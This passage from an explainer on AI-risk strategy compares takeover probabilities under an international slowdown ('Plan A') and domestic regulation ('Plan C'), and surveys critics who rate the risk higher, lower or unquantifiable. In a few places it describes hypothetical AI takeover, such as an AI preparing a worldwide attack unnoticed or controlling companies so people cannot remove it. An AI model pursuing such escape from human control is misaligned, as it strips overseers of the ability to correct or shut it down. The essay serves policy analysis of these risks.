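If the foreign company's AI is at least as dangerous as unregulated American AI, the second six months of delay do more harm than good, so the government should stop slowing its companies while they still have some of their lead. If the foreign company is more careful, or can use safety research that American companies have published, a full year of delay is better.

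One reason to publish safety research, even though Chinese companies can read it, is that any safety method they adopt lowers the risk of takeover whoever builds powerful AI first. It also makes a longer American slowdown less risky. The benefit would disappear if the same publications helped those companies build more capable models sooner.

### Critics who think the risk is higher

In *The Problem*, MIRI researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) predict human extinction, not just a loss of control, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods.

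Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that even Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In his view, the honest answer would be to back off, and people probably wouldn't listen. But he thinks attempting Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether. Domestic rules might have some of the same effect if auditors found alarming behavior and were free to publish it.

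Mowshowitz is less sure. He respects people who consider alignment close to hopeless under Alexander's broad version of Plan C, but thinks it could also be difficult yet quite achievable.

Chips would pile up during a deal, which is a separate reason to think Lifland's 28% for Plan A is too low. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would then be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in the first case and about 15 hours in the second.

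Suppose half of all deals collapsed, and 90% of the collapses led to a takeover. Even if the deals that held carried only a 20% takeover risk, the overall risk would be 55%, the same as Lifland's estimate for domestic regulation. A treaty's advantage over Plan C therefore depends heavily on how long the treaty lasts and whether the two governments could disable the extra chips if it failed.

Some people would also object that the estimates count a deliberate handover to AI as success. In AI 2040's Plan A story, people eventually hand so much over to AI that they could no longer shut it all down, but this isn't a misaligned takeover because they do it on purpose, with AI they believe to be aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence either involves such a handover or is at least as bad. Anyone who also considers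 a deliberate handover a disaster would put the risk higher under every plan.

### Critics who think the risk is lower

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A's premises so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. He describes a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Kaveh, a physicist, accepts that AI could surpass the best humans and have goals that people don't want. But Kaveh argues that it would still have to move enormous amounts of material to build a machine civilization, and would have to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Kaveh thinks writers who predict extinction treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough hacker can break into, and calls AI-caused extinction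 within the decade highly unrealistic.

This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover. An AI that depended on human miners and factory workers would have a reason to keep them alive. It might still control the companies they worked for, and they might have no way to remove it.

If the critics are right about takeover as well, the benefit of Plan C is much smaller. For example, if a race carried a 2% risk of takeover and domestic regulation lowered it in the same proportion as in Lifland's estimates, the risk would fall to about 1.5%. A one-in-200 chance of preventing a permanent loss of control could still justify some delay, but it would be harder to defend taking nine-tenths of a company's research chips.

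### Critics who distrust the numbers

Other readers doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on these outcomes. Mowshowitz quotes Andy Masley, who reviewed an early version of AI 2040 and says he has "zero clue" how hard alignment is or how well AI will substitute for human labor. Masley was still surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in its conclusions once he accepted its assumptions. Buterin has only medium confidence in his own argument, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* he calls anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is heading "totally crazy."

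The AI 2040 team concedes much of this. In *Plan A*, a post on further research published the day after AI 2040, Larsen (2026) wrote that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He added that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth, which makes it more likely that those plans have hidden difficulties.

That applies to Plan C more than to most of the others. AI 2040 spends most of its 90 pages on the verified slowdown and gives each of the other plans a short story. No law compels the pause in its Plan C story, so Lifland's 45% estimate for domestic regulation is for a plan that AI 2040 does not yet have a story about.
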